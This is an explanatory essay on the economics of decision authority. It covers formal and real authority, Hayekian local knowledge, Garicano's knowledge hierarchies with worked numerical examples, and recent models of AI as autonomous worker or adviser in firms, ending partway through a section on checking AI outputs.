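# Will capable AI concentrate or disperse decision authority within firms and states?

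## What decision authority is and how to tell who holds it

Decision authority is the power to settle a question for an organization, whether a rule grants that power or someone has it in practice. Firms and governments divide it among many people. A board approves a merger, a shift supervisor decides who works on Sunday, and a local official decides whether a family qualifies for help. Centralization moves such decisions towards the top of an organization, and dispersal, or decentralization, moves them away from it. How an organization divides its decisions depends partly on who has the relevant knowledge and how easily people can share it. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes both, and economists disagree about whether it will centralize or disperse decisions. Some of them disagree about the evidence, but some of the disagreement arises because they use "centralization" to mean different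 things.

A plant manager wants to buy a machine for $80,000. In one company, he buys it without asking anyone. In another, headquarters lets him spend up to $100,000 on equipment without approval, so he can buy this machine but not one at twice the price. In a third, he has to write a proposal, which someone at headquarters approves or rejects. In a fourth, headquarters chooses the machine and tells him to install it.

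Large companies often divide the authority over a single purchase, such as a new machine, among several people. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) distinguishes the right to propose and carry out a decision from the right to approve it and check the results. A plant manager may hold the first right and his superior the second, so there may be no single person who decided to buy the machine.

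### Formal and real authority

Suppose a firm's rules require headquarters to approve every machine purchase, and headquarters has signed every proposal for ten years. In practice the plant manager decides, even though headquarters has the right to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that the gap is wide in politics too, since a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

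Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a superior who may refuse proposals might keep signing them. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would be a bad mistake, so neither wants to choose without information. The subordinate puts in effort to investigate and has probability *e* of learning what every project would yield. The superior does the same, with probability *E*. Their interests only partly overlap, since the plant manager may prefer a machine that is pleasant to run or looks good on his record.

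If the superior has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever he proposed. If she has not and he has, her best move is to accept his proposal: it may not be the project she would have chosen, but on average it beats doing nothing. He then has real authority without any formal authority. Write *B* for the profit from her favourite project and *α* for the share of that profit she can expect from his. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she expects

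*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

if she keeps the last word. If she gives it up, he chooses whenever he is informed, and she expects

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

In an invented example, her favourite machine is worth $100,000 to her and his is worth $60,000 to her on average. She has a 20% chance of learning the facts, and he has a 50% chance. Keeping the final decision is worth $44,000 to her. Handing it to him is worth $40,000 if everyone works exactly as before, so she loses $4,000 by giving up control.

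But delegation changes how hard he works. While she can overrule him, his research is wasted whenever she has done her own and prefers something else. Once she cannot, he has more reason to learn the facts. If his chance of learning them rises to 80%, and hers drops to 10% because she has less reason to look, delegation is worth $50,000. Whether to delegate therefore depends on how much harder he works as a result. A superior who already knows the subject well has little to gain from delegating, and in the model she gains nothing once *E* is at least as large as *α*.

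Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that give subordinates real authority without a change in the rules. A superior who supervises too many people cannot check each proposal, and urgent decisions leave no time for checking. Good performance measures also give subordinates more authority, because a superior can pay for results instead of monitoring decisions. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where the corporate office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to tie to pay. In intermediate arrangements, a subordinate may act first and the superior can reverse the decision later at some loss, so she steps in only when the stakes justify it.

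Real authority can therefore move without anyone changing a rule. If the superior gets a tool that shows her what the plant manager knows, *E* goes up. She overrules him more often, and he has less reason to find things out. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, finds a related trade-off in choosing whether an employee or an AI should make a decision. The AI's choices may match the principal's wishes better, but an employee with no say has less motive to learn. Where the employee's effort matters, the principal is more likely to leave the decision with the employee, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

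Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss cannot give formal authority away at all, because she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On their account, a $100,000 spending limit is a promise not to overturn spending below that amount, and it lasts only as long as keeping it is worth more to the boss than breaking it. That seems right for most decisions inside a firm, but less so where a charter or constitution assigns the decision and a court will enforce the assignment.

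### Knowledge on the spot

In Aghion and Tirole's model, either party can learn the facts by working at it. An older argument, from the economist Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), concerns facts that a distant superior could hardly learn at all. Hayek was writing against central planning of a whole economy. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge is of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Examples include knowing that a machine stands idle part of the day or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date.

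People can't send this local knowledge to the centre as statistics, because compiling a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The asset register at headquarters may list one press in working order, while the plant manager knows that it jams in damp weather and that a plant down the road is closing and will sell a better one this month. Hayek concluded that such decisions must go to the "man on the spot". He added that this man also needs to know how his choice fits into the wider economy, a condition that people who cite Hayek sometimes leave out. In a market, he gets that information from prices, in a very compressed form.

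Jensen and Meckling applied the argument to decisions inside the firm. They call knowledge specific if it is expensive to pass from one person to another, and general if it is cheap. The recipient has to understand it well enough to act, so mailing someone a physics textbook does not count. They also observe that local knowledge is hard to send to headquarters because nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter. After a mistake, it often looks as if a single message would have prevented it, but the plant would have had to send every fact, and headquarters would have had to absorb them all.

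To make a good decision, the person with the right to decide must also have the relevant knowledge. This can happen by passing the knowledge to that person or by transferring the right to someone who already knows enough. Markets tend to bring knowledge and rights together on their own, since whoever can make the best use of an asset will usually pay the most for it. Inside a firm, an employee cannot sell the right to run a machine and keep the money, so someone has to assign decision rights and monitor how people use them.

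As a decision moves down from the chief executive's office, the firm loses less from poor information, until the decision reaches the person with the relevant knowledge. But it loses more from conflicting aims at every step. The best level for the decision is the one where a further step down would reduce the first loss by as much as it increased the second. On these assumptions, that level is somewhat above the person who knows most, which amends Hayek's argument. Specific knowledge is also not always found at the bottom of the firm. The finance chief, for example, probably knows more than any plant manager about how much the company should borrow.

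Jensen and Meckling expected no single effect from information technology. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used it to give headquarters detailed, timely reports from its shops and to send the shops instructions, sometimes hour by hour. The department-store chain J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who then chose their own stock. Headquarters in New York had made most of those choices before. In both companies, decision authority moved to the people who received the information.

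Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, studied firms in the United States and ten OECD countries through the Great Recession. In the sectors that the crisis hit hardest, firms that had already delegated more power to plant managers did better than centralized ones. The paper's explanation, which is close to Hayek's, is that local information and quick action are worth more in turbulent times. The crisis did not cause the delegation, which came first, but firms that delegate may differ from others in ways that also help in a slump.

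### Four quantities that move separately

One thing to measure is where decisions are made. If the power to buy the $80,000 machine moves from the plant to headquarters, the company has centralized that decision, even though its organization chart and payroll have not changed.

Knowing that AI has removed a layer of management from a firm doesn't tell us who now makes the decisions. If a company abolishes the regional managers who used to approve machines, their power to approve could move up to headquarters or down to the plants, and the company would have one fewer layer either way. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models how AI can, under certain conditions, remove a layer of management and give each remaining manager more subordinates, but the paper states that its model does not fully explain how formal decision rights are allocated.

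Firm size is a third quantity, and evidence suggests that a firm can grow while its headquarters makes a smaller share of its decisions. *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) studied almost 4,000 manufacturers in twelve countries and found that larger firms left more decisions to their plant managers. The paper's explanation is that a chief executive has limited time and can run more plants by answering fewer questions from each. Market concentration, the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms, is a separate quantity because it describes an industry rather than the inside of a firm.

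Political power, finally, is the ability to shape laws and public policy as one wants. A retailer might let a thousand store managers choose their own stock and still lobby the government as a single company. The owner of a ten-person workshop may decide everything in it and have no influence outside. A national leader might let towns run their own schools while taking control of the courts, which would disperse everyday decisions but concentrate political power.

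Writers on AI often expect these quantities to rise together. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and add that economic centralization can lead to political centralization. They may be right about all of this, but each prediction needs its own evidence. Proof that firms have grown, for example, would not show that local managers have lost autonomy.

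### Ways of measuring authority

The most concrete measure is the spending limit. Bloom and colleagues asked plant managers how much they could invest without prior authorization from headquarters. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *2015 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2015), plants answer a similar question by choosing one of five bands, from under $1,000 to $1 million or more. Sums of money are easy to compare across firms, but the bands are wide, so a plant whose limit rose from $100,000 to $900,000 would choose the same one. A spending limit also covers only one kind of decision, and managers may have more authority over some kinds than others. Japanese plant managers in Bloom and colleagues' data, for example, had little say over hiring but more over investment. The limit also reflects the formal rule, so it doesn't show whether a manager who needs approval always gets it.

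Some surveys try to measure who actually decides. Bloom and colleagues' interviewers asked managers open questions, followed them up, and scored decisions on hiring, new products and marketing from 1, where headquarters decides everything, to 5, where the plant manager does. A manager who needed approval but had never been refused scored 4, and one who got it about 80% of the time scored 3. This method comes closer to measuring real authority, but the scores are noisy. When different interviewers questioned managers at other plants of 72 of the firms, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.51. If both plants follow the same company-wide practice, about half of the variation in scores is error, but some of it may reflect real differences between plants. National averages are less noisy, and across ten countries they had a correlation of 0.83 with a separate index of how much fiscal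 power governments leave to provinces and towns. That is some evidence that the scores are valid, though ten countries is a small sample.

Researchers can also count layers of management and measure spans of control, the number of people who report directly to each manager. Organization charts and personnel records make this easy, even for past years. These measures are indirect evidence of authority. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning implies that a manager with thirty subordinates cannot check much of what they do, so a wide span should give subordinates more freedom, but this inference is weaker if software does the checking.

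One could instead count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, look at whom the final decisions benefit, or find out whose favor people in the organization seek, as Aghion and Tirole suggest. The count can mislead because subordinates may not propose what they expect to be refused. Suppose a plant manager knows that headquarters dislikes a certain supplier and stops proposing that supplier's machines. Headquarters then never overrules him, and he scores a 4 on the interviewers' scale.

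## Why cheap communication centralizes and cheap knowledge disperses

Jensen and Meckling assumed that someone in the firm already has the relevant knowledge, and asked how to bring it together with the right to decide. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano asked who should acquire the knowledge in the first place. A factory could teach every machine operator to repair every fault, but that would be expensive. Or it could teach the operators the everyday repairs and train one engineer to handle the rest. That saves on teaching, but each question the operators ask takes up some of the engineer's time. Such an organization is a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve the common problems and pass rarer ones up to people who know more. In *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) credit the economist Harold Demsetz's phrase "direction substitutes for education" as the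 best statement of the idea.

The theory's main prediction is that cheaper communication centralizes decisions and cheaper knowledge disperses them. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, ambassadors in distant countries could decide matters as grave as war and peace, because they could not consult their governments in time. Today ministers can tell them what to do, and they rarely make major decisions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they have much better access to medical information.

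### Knowing or asking

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) set out the theory using a firm with two layers, workers and the managers who act as their experts. In each period, a worker faces a range of problems and can produce nothing until he or someone else in the firm has solved them all. The problems are ordered on a line from 0, the most common, to 1, the rarest. The worker learns to solve those from 0 up to a point *z* and asks an expert about the rest. In the model, solving a problem is the same as deciding it, so *z* measures the worker's autonomy.

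The function *f*(*z*) gives how often problems near *z* come up, and it falls as *z* rises. *F*(*z*) is the share of all problems that lie between 0 and *z*. The worker solves a share *F*(*z*) himself and passes the remaining 1 − *F*(*z*) upward. A worker who has learned half of the line might solve three quarters of the problems he meets, because he knows the common ones.

The firm pays for the worker's knowledge and for the expert's time. Teaching a worker the whole line would cost *a*ₚ, so teaching him up to *z* costs *a*ₚ*z*. The communication cost, *h*, is the expert time that each question takes, so on average one worker uses up *h*(1 − *F*(*z*)) of an expert. An expert costs *a*ₘ to train and *w*ₘ in wages. The firm chooses *z* to make this cost per worker as low as possible:

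*a*ₚ*z* + *h*(1 − *F*(*z*))(*a*ₘ + *w*ₘ).

The first term is the cost of teaching, which rises with *z*, and the second is the cost of expert time, which falls as *z* rises. The expression leaves out the worker's own wage because, in the model, the firm pays it regardless of what he knows.

### Why the expert gets the exceptions

So far the model has assumed that the worker learns the most common problems, but Garicano proved that this is the best arrangement. Suppose an operator can fix a fault that stops his machine one day in a hundred, while only the engineer can fix another that stops it one day in ten. If the two repairs take equally long to learn, the factory can swap who learns which. Training costs stay the same and both faults still get fixed, but the operator now calls the engineer one day in a hundred instead of one day in ten. A swap like this saves expert time whenever a worker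 can solve a rarer problem than one he has to ask about. The result is management by exception, in which superiors handle only what their subordinates cannot solve.

It matters that both repairs take equally long to learn. Bloom and colleagues scale the line so that stretches of equal length take equal effort to learn, so "common" means common relative to the effort of learning. A fault that occurs every week but takes three years of training to understand may still belong with the engineer.

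The operator could also skip the superior and go straight to whoever knows the answer, as people with an electrical problem go to an electrician. Bloom and colleagues say that expertise is organized side by side in this way when it is easy to match problems with solutions. A hierarchy is more useful when matching is hard because someone who is stuck often can't tell what kind of problem he has. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg think this is realistic where knowledge is hard to write down, as tacit knowledge is.

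### How much the worker should learn

Suppose the firm considers teaching the worker slightly more. The extra knowledge costs *a*ₚ for each unit of the line. In return he stops asking about problems near *z*, which come up with frequency *f*(*z*), and each of those questions would have taken *h* of the time of an expert who costs *a*ₘ + *w*ₘ. The firm should go on teaching him until the cost equals the saving:

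*a*ₚ = *h f*(*z*)(*a*ₘ + *w*ₘ).

Only problems to the left of this point come up often enough to be worth teaching. If communication gets cheaper, the right-hand side of the equation falls because a question costs less to answer. The firm restores the balance by stopping at a more common problem, so *z* falls and the expert decides more. If knowledge gets cheaper for workers, the left-hand side falls, the firm stops at a rarer problem, and *z* rises.

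This example uses invented numbers to show the sizes involved. Let *f*(*z*) = 2(1 − *z*), so the rarest problems hardly ever occur and the worker refers a share (1 − *z*)² of his problems to an expert. A worker's output is 1, and all costs are in the same units. An expert costs 2 in training and wages. Teaching a worker everything would cost 0.5, and answering all the questions of a worker who knew nothing would take half of an expert's time, so *h* is 0.5.

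The condition becomes 0.5 = 0.5 × 2(1 − *z*) × 2, so *z* = 0.75. The worker passes up 6.25% of his problems and uses one thirty-second of an expert's time, so each expert can serve 32 workers. Teaching and expert time together cost the firm 0.4375 per worker, compared with 0.5 if it taught him everything and 1, his whole output, if it taught him nothing.

| | *h* | *a*ₚ | Autonomy (*z*) | Problems passed up | Workers per expert |
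|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.25% | 32 |
| Communication cost halved | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 16 |
| Knowledge cost halved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.56% | 128 |
| Both halved | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6.25% | 64 |

In this example, when an expert can answer each question in half the time, workers ask four times as many questions, so the expert can serve only half as many workers. But the span of control does not always narrow. Once *h* falls to 0.125, workers stop learning anything, and each expert serves eight of them. They can't ask more questions than they already do, so any further fall in *h* widens the span again. Bloom and colleagues therefore make no prediction about how cheaper communication affects the span. They do predict that cheaper knowledge for workers widens it, because workers ask fewer questions and each takes as long to answer as before.

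In the last row of the table, the number of workers per expert doubles from 32 to 64, but the workers decide exactly what they decided before. A researcher who looked only at that ratio might wrongly conclude that the workers had gained freedom.

### Why information technology has no single effect

That row also shows why the theory makes no prediction about information technology as a whole. Rearranging the condition gives

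*f*(*z*) = *a*ₚ / [*h*(*a*ₘ + *w*ₘ)].

If the expert's cost stays fixed, the worker's autonomy depends only on the ratio of the knowledge cost to the communication cost. Halving both costs changes neither the ratio nor *z*. Much office technology lowers both. An employee with a computer can look up the rule for a case or email his boss to ask. Bloom and colleagues therefore expect the number of computers per employee to have no clear effect. Predicting where decisions will be made requires knowing which cost will fall by a larger proportion.

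The assumption that the expert's cost stays fixed matters, because a technology that helps workers learn will often help experts learn too. Suppose that 0.5 of the expert's cost of 2 is training and the other 1.5 is wages. If knowledge becomes half as expensive for everyone, the expert costs 1.75. Cheaper knowledge alone still raises the worker's autonomy, *z*, though to 0.86 instead of 0.875. But if communication costs also halve, *z* falls from 0.75 to about 0.71, because experts have become slightly cheaper and the firm uses them a little more. A technology that improved learning and communication equally would then centralize decisions slightly.

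### More than two layers

Garicano's original theory allows any number of layers. A worker who is stuck asks someone in the layer above, who asks the next layer if she doesn't know either. The organization may decide that the rarest problems aren't worth solving. Each person who receives a question spends time understanding it, even if she can't answer it. The best structure is a pyramid, with each layer smaller than the one below.

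In this fuller version, cheaper knowledge leads to fewer layers, more autonomy for workers and wider spans of control, because workers who can solve more problems themselves leave less for the upper layers to do. Cheaper communication adds layers because it makes a tall hierarchy more worthwhile. Under this theory, cheaper knowledge could therefore lead a firm to lose a layer of management and disperse decisions at the same time.

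Growth can also reduce what workers know. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain that a firm that expands a lot does better to add a layer with a few experts than to train its whole workforce further. The people below those experts can then know less. If the firm expands only a little and adds no layer, its managers soon run out of time, so the people below them have to learn more.

The survey reports that Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg found this pattern in the pay of French manufacturers between 2002 and 2007. Firms with a single layer paid an average of €27.17 an hour. The bottom layer earned €18.15 in firms with two layers and €16.91 in firms with three. Firms with different numbers of layers may differ in other ways, but the researchers also followed the same firms over time. Average pay in a firm's existing layers fell when it added a layer and rose when it grew without adding one.

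This supports the theory's account of who learns what. It is weaker evidence about authority, because pay is only a proxy for knowledge and the data do not record who made decisions. It is also consistent with Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen's finding that larger manufacturers leave more decisions to their plant managers. A growing company could give its plant managers more power over investment while the workers under them learned less and asked for help more often.

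### Two kinds of decision

A plant manager answers the questions workers refer to him, but he also faces decisions of his own, such as whether to buy a machine or hire someone. He can make these decisions himself or refer them to headquarters. Bloom and colleagues extend the model to include both parts of his job, so he is at the top of the production hierarchy and the bottom of the management hierarchy.

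Let *x* be the range of investment and hiring decisions that the plant manager settles himself, *g*(*x*) how often decisions near *x* come up, and *C* the cost of an executive at headquarters, including training. The firm weighs the cost of teaching the plant manager against the cost of the executive's time, just as it did for workers and plant managers. The best *x* satisfies

*a*ₘ = *h g*(*x*)*C*.

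Cheaper communication centralizes decisions at both levels, moving them from workers to plant managers and from plant managers to headquarters. When knowledge becomes cheaper for workers, they gain authority over production, but the plant manager's authority over investment, *x*, stays the same because the condition for *x* does not include the workers' cost of knowledge, *a*ₚ.

When it becomes easier for plant managers to acquire knowledge, investment decisions move down to them from headquarters, while some of the workers' decisions move up to them. A manager who can learn about finance more easily makes more investment decisions himself. He also costs less to train and uses less of headquarters' time, so it pays the firm to employ more managers per worker and to let workers learn less and ask their managers more.

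Suppose that an executive at headquarters costs 4, a plant manager earns a wage of 1, and both kinds of decision follow the same distribution as problems in the earlier example. The communication cost and the workers' knowledge cost are again 0.5. If the plant manager's knowledge cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the share of investment and hiring decisions that he refers to headquarters drops from about 1.6% to 0.4%. Meanwhile, the share of production problems that workers bring to him rises from about 6.5% to 11%, and he has 18 workers under him instead of 31. Whether this firm has centralized therefore depends on which decisions are being considered.

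### Who gains and loses in pay

The two-layer model takes wages as given and assumes that everyone is equally able to learn, apart from differences in the technology they use. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, drop both assumptions. People differ in how easily they learn, choose their jobs accordingly and form teams, and wages adjust until supply meets demand. The slowest learners become production workers and the fastest run the organizations. More skilled workers end up with more skilled managers because the questions they ask are harder. Compared with an economy where everyone works alone, less skilled workers learn and earn relatively less, because they can rely on someone else's knowledge.

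Cheaper communication lets the best experts lead larger teams, with more layers between them and the workers, and raises the experts' pay. It also makes workers' pay more equal, partly because their own knowledge matters less and partly because they now work for similar bosses. Before, a worker who was slightly better than another might have had a much better manager, who made him far more productive. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this equalizing effect the "shadow of superstars", and it falls most heavily on people who narrowly fail to become managers. When knowledge becomes cheaper, everyone learns more, which widens the pay gaps both among workers and among managers, but firms become smaller and have fewer layers.

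The theory predicts that easier communication makes organizations larger and leaves their workers with fewer decisions, while easier access to knowledge does the opposite. This gives some support to writers who expect firm size and centralization to rise together. But in the theory, size does not cause centralization. Both depend on how easy it is to communicate and to acquire knowledge, so a firm that grew because demand for its product rose may not follow this pattern.

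### What the model leaves out

In the model, whoever knows the answer decides. The worker needs no permission and nobody overrules him afterwards, so *z* is closer to real authority than formal authority. Making knowledge easier to acquire may help a bank clerk judge loans, but it does not remove a rule that someone else must sign them.

The model also assumes that everyone wants to maximize the firm's profit, so it leaves out people like Aghion and Tirole's plant manager, who might prefer a machine that looks good on his record. When interests conflict, technology affects delegation by changing what a superior can monitor. Better measures of results lead her to delegate more, as Aghion and Tirole noted, but if she can watch how people work, she may delegate less. Bloom and colleagues cite Baker and Hubbard's finding that when on-board computers recorded how carefully truckers drove, companies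 brought more trucking in-house and delegated less.

Later work considers one kind of conflict, in which experts may exaggerate how much they know and workers may exaggerate how hard their problems are. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo showed that these lies undermine a market in which people buy advice one question at a time. A contract in which the experts own the output and pay the workers partly by results solves the problem. Law firms look much like this, with partners who hold the equity and associates who receive a salary and a bonus. The knowledge hierarchy can therefore survive some dishonesty if the firm can write such contracts.

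The model also treats every problem as separate, though two plants that share a supplier or a customer may need to act together. Bloom and colleagues point out that cheaper communication could then disperse decisions, because plant managers could coordinate with each other without going through headquarters. Nobody in the model cares about power for its own sake. In practice, a chief executive might insist on approving purchases because she likes being in charge, and an engineer might avoid teaching operators a repair so that they keep needing him.

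In the basic model, technology helps people know things or ask about them, but it doesn't do the work. Bloom and colleagues briefly consider a machine that takes over the most routine tasks. The hardest problem the worker handles stays the same, because teaching him a harder one is no more worthwhile than before. The manager's share of the tasks is also unchanged. But the machine now handles the most common problems, so the worker decides less than he used to, even though no one above him decides more.

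Bloom and colleagues do not deny that these other forces exist, but they call their own explanation "first order" and defend it mainly by comparing predictions. If technology mattered chiefly because it made coordination easier, both cheaper information and cheaper communication should disperse decisions. If it mattered chiefly because it let headquarters learn what subordinates knew, both should centralize them. Only the knowledge hierarchy predicts that cheaper information disperses decisions while cheaper communication centralizes them. They looked for that pattern in manufacturing plants and checked that differences in incentive pay did not explain it.

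This defence is reasonable, but it supports the theory's claim about knowledge better than its claim about communication. A headquarters that wanted control for its own sake would also use a cheaper network to take over decisions, so centralization after a fall in communication costs could come from that desire instead. The desire for control would be a weaker explanation for why the same headquarters let plant managers decide more once those managers had better information.

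## AI as worker and as adviser in a knowledge hierarchy

Suppose a machine operator used to call the engineer about faults he couldn't repair and now asks an AI system. The system may have made knowledge easier for him to acquire, or it may only be an expert that is easier to consult. Bloom and colleagues' model makes opposite predictions about decision authority in the two cases.

In the earlier example, halving the cost of teaching the operator raised *z* from 0.75 to 0.875. If AI instead halves the cost of an expert, from 2 to 1, the condition for the best *z* becomes 0.5 = 0.5 × 2(1 − *z*) × 1. Then *z* falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the operator refers 25% of his problems instead of 6.25%.

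One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine taking the system away. An operator who used it to learn the repair can still fix the fault, but one who asked for the answer every time has to call the engineer again. The same system can be used either way, so its technical features don't determine which case applies.

Asking a machine also differs from asking an engineer because the question need not reach a superior. If the operator chose the system himself and can judge its advice, he still makes the decision, as he would after consulting a manual. But if headquarters set the system to recommend replacing worn parts instead of repairing them, and he follows that advice without being able to judge it, headquarters has in effect decided. In the example, he refers a quarter of his problems to the system in both cases, but he has real authority over all his problems in the first case and only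 three quarters of them in the second.

### Putting AI into the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) models AI as agents that take jobs in the hierarchy alongside people, rather than as a technology that makes learning or communication easier. Ide and Talamàs argue that AI, unlike earlier software, can acquire tacit knowledge by learning from examples. A firm can use an engineer's tacit knowledge only when she is available, but it can run as many copies of an AI as its computing power allows.

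Each person in the model has a fixed level of knowledge, *z*, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. Because knowledge is fixed, firms choose whom to hire for which job, not how much to teach them. A person may work alone, or a firm may hire several workers and one "solver" who helps them when they are stuck. Each request takes *h* of the solver's time, even if she doesn't know the answer, so she can serve 1/[*h*(1 − *z*)] workers with knowledge *z*. With *h* = 0.5, that means four workers who can solve half of their problems or eight who can solve three quarters. Before AI, as in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, the people who know most become solvers, and the best of them help the most knowledgeable workers.

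All AI agents have the same knowledge, *z*ₐᵢ, and each uses one unit of rented computing power. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people can work with, but not enough to pursue every available project. Some AI agents therefore work alone. Each produces *z*ₐᵢ on average, so competition between firms sets the rent at that amount.

An autonomous AI can do any job that a person with the same knowledge can do. Ide and Talamàs call such an AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver.

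Basic AI supplies cheap routine labour. Workers' wages fall, firms want more solvers, and the most knowledgeable workers move up into those jobs. AI agents are then the most knowledgeable workers available, so the best solvers supervise them. The remaining human workers have to rely on less knowledgeable solvers than before, so they produce less.

Advanced AI supplies cheap expertise and moves people in the other direction, turning the least knowledgeable solvers into workers. The least knowledgeable workers turn to AI for help and gain because that help is better or cheaper. The most knowledgeable people gain from both kinds of AI, since they can use cheap AI workers to apply their knowledge to more problems.

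An earlier version of the paper, by Ide and Talamàs (2024), illustrates the model with *h* = 0.5 and people's knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1. The basic AI in the illustration can solve 25% of problems and the advanced AI 85%. Solving the model for these values gives the following results.

| | People who are workers | People who work alone | People who are solvers | Largest number of workers per solver, including AI | People who earn more than before |
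|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 0% | 24% | 8.5 | – |
| Basic AI | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 2.7 | Top 52% |
| Advanced AI | 85% | 0% | 15% | 13.3 | Bottom 63% and top 5% |

The least knowledgeable worker in this example can't solve any problems alone. His solver could handle 76% of problems before AI, but the new solver he gets after basic AI arrives can handle only 37.5%.

An AI's effect also depends on the economy. Where communication is better or people know more, it takes more knowledge to become a problem-solver. The same system could therefore be basic in a rich country, moving people into problem-solving, and advanced in a poor one, moving them into routine work. Ide and Talamàs contrast this with better communication, which always moves people from problem-solving to routine work.

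### What "more decentralized" means in the model

The 2024 version reported that basic AI makes firms smaller and less decentralized, while advanced AI makes them larger and more decentralized. It measures decentralization by span of control, because a solver can supervise more workers only if those workers solve more problems on their own. In an all-human firm with *h* fixed, span of control is a reasonable measure of how much the workers decide.

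But Ide and Talamàs count AI agents as workers too, since their model treats an AI agent and an equally knowledgeable person as interchangeable. In the example with advanced AI, the most "decentralized" firms have one person supervising about thirteen AI agents, so they have no human subordinates who could gain authority. The result also concerns the largest and smallest firms and spans of control, not the average.

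Counting people instead of spans of control gives the opposite result. Because knowledge is fixed, a person who remains a worker solves the same problems alone as before, but AI changes how many people have the job of settling harder ones. In the example, basic AI raises the share of people with that job from 24% to 62.5%, although most of them supervise machines. Advanced AI lowers it to 15%. So basic AI, which the paper associates with less decentralized firms, spreads authority over difficult problems among more people.

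The later manuscript of the published paper drops decentralization from its main findings and leaves AI's effects on firm size and decentralization to an online appendix. The main text keeps a narrower result about individual solvers. With basic AI, some existing solvers supervise more workers and others fewer, while with advanced AI, everyone who remains a solver supervises more.

The 2024 result about the largest spans still follows from the remaining propositions. With basic AI, the largest span falls because no worker knows more than the AI. With advanced AI, it rises because some former solvers become workers. But the result gives little indication of whether people lower down in a firm decide more.

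### An AI that can only advise

Some AI systems cannot do the work themselves, for technical reasons or because regulations forbid it. In the model, these non-autonomous systems can only be solvers, which advise workers. Computing power that nobody needs for advice stands idle, so its rent falls to zero.

Firms then compete for workers who can use the free advice, and the workers keep the benefit. In the example with *z*ₐᵢ = 0.85, where a solved problem is worth 1, a person who can solve nothing alone earns 0.36 before AI. He earns 0.85 if the AI can only advise, but only 0.43 if it is autonomous, because his firm must then pay rent for it. The most knowledgeable people generally prefer autonomous AI because it can do routine work for them, whereas AI that can only advise just competes with them. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI, so Ide and Talamàs conclude that restricting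 autonomy trades output for equality.

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between AI as worker and AI as adviser to explain why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. Experiments that gave people an AI assistant often found the largest gains among the least skilled. Studies that found larger gains for skilled people may have measured the effects of AI doing routine work. In a November 2025 presentation of their paper, Ide and Talamàs suggested that researchers measure an AI's "Action Quotient" as well as its intelligence.

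These results concern pay, which can rise without any increase in authority. The person who earns 0.85 with an AI adviser asks it about every problem he meets. He is better off, but he decides something himself only if he can question the AI's answers.

Ide and Talamàs's main model allows only two layers, so a worker who asks the AI can't then ask a person as well. A worker who knows nearly as much as the AI prefers to ask a person, because the AI is unlikely to know anything he doesn't. They also describe a case in which firms can have any number of layers and asking takes none of the worker's time. Everyone who knew less than the AI would then consult it first, which would in effect raise them all to its level of knowledge. It would hardly matter for output whether a worker had learned a solution or looked it up, but it could matter for authority if someone else controlled what he found.

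### Who checks the AI

In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI either solves a problem or doesn't, and a failure needs no special checking. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, drop this assumption. Their AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and the firm has a person check every answer. That person must know enough to recognize a mistake.

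Their model, like Bloom and colleagues', describes a single firm that chooses how much its workers should know and has experts who can solve every problem. AI can enter at the worker or expert level, and at either one it can replace human effort or assist it.

When AI does the workers' easiest tasks, the workers check its output and redo what is wrong. Let *r* be the share of tasks the AI does and *q* its error rate. Checking a task takes *t*ᵥ of a worker's time and redoing one takes *t*ᵣ. The firm needs

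1 − *r* + *r*(*t*ᵥ + *qt*ᵣ)

units of worker time for each problem, where doing every task by hand would take 1. If this sum is below 1, the firm needs fewer workers, so it can afford more knowledgeable ones who ask the experts less often. They must also know at least as much as the AI, or they couldn't check it.

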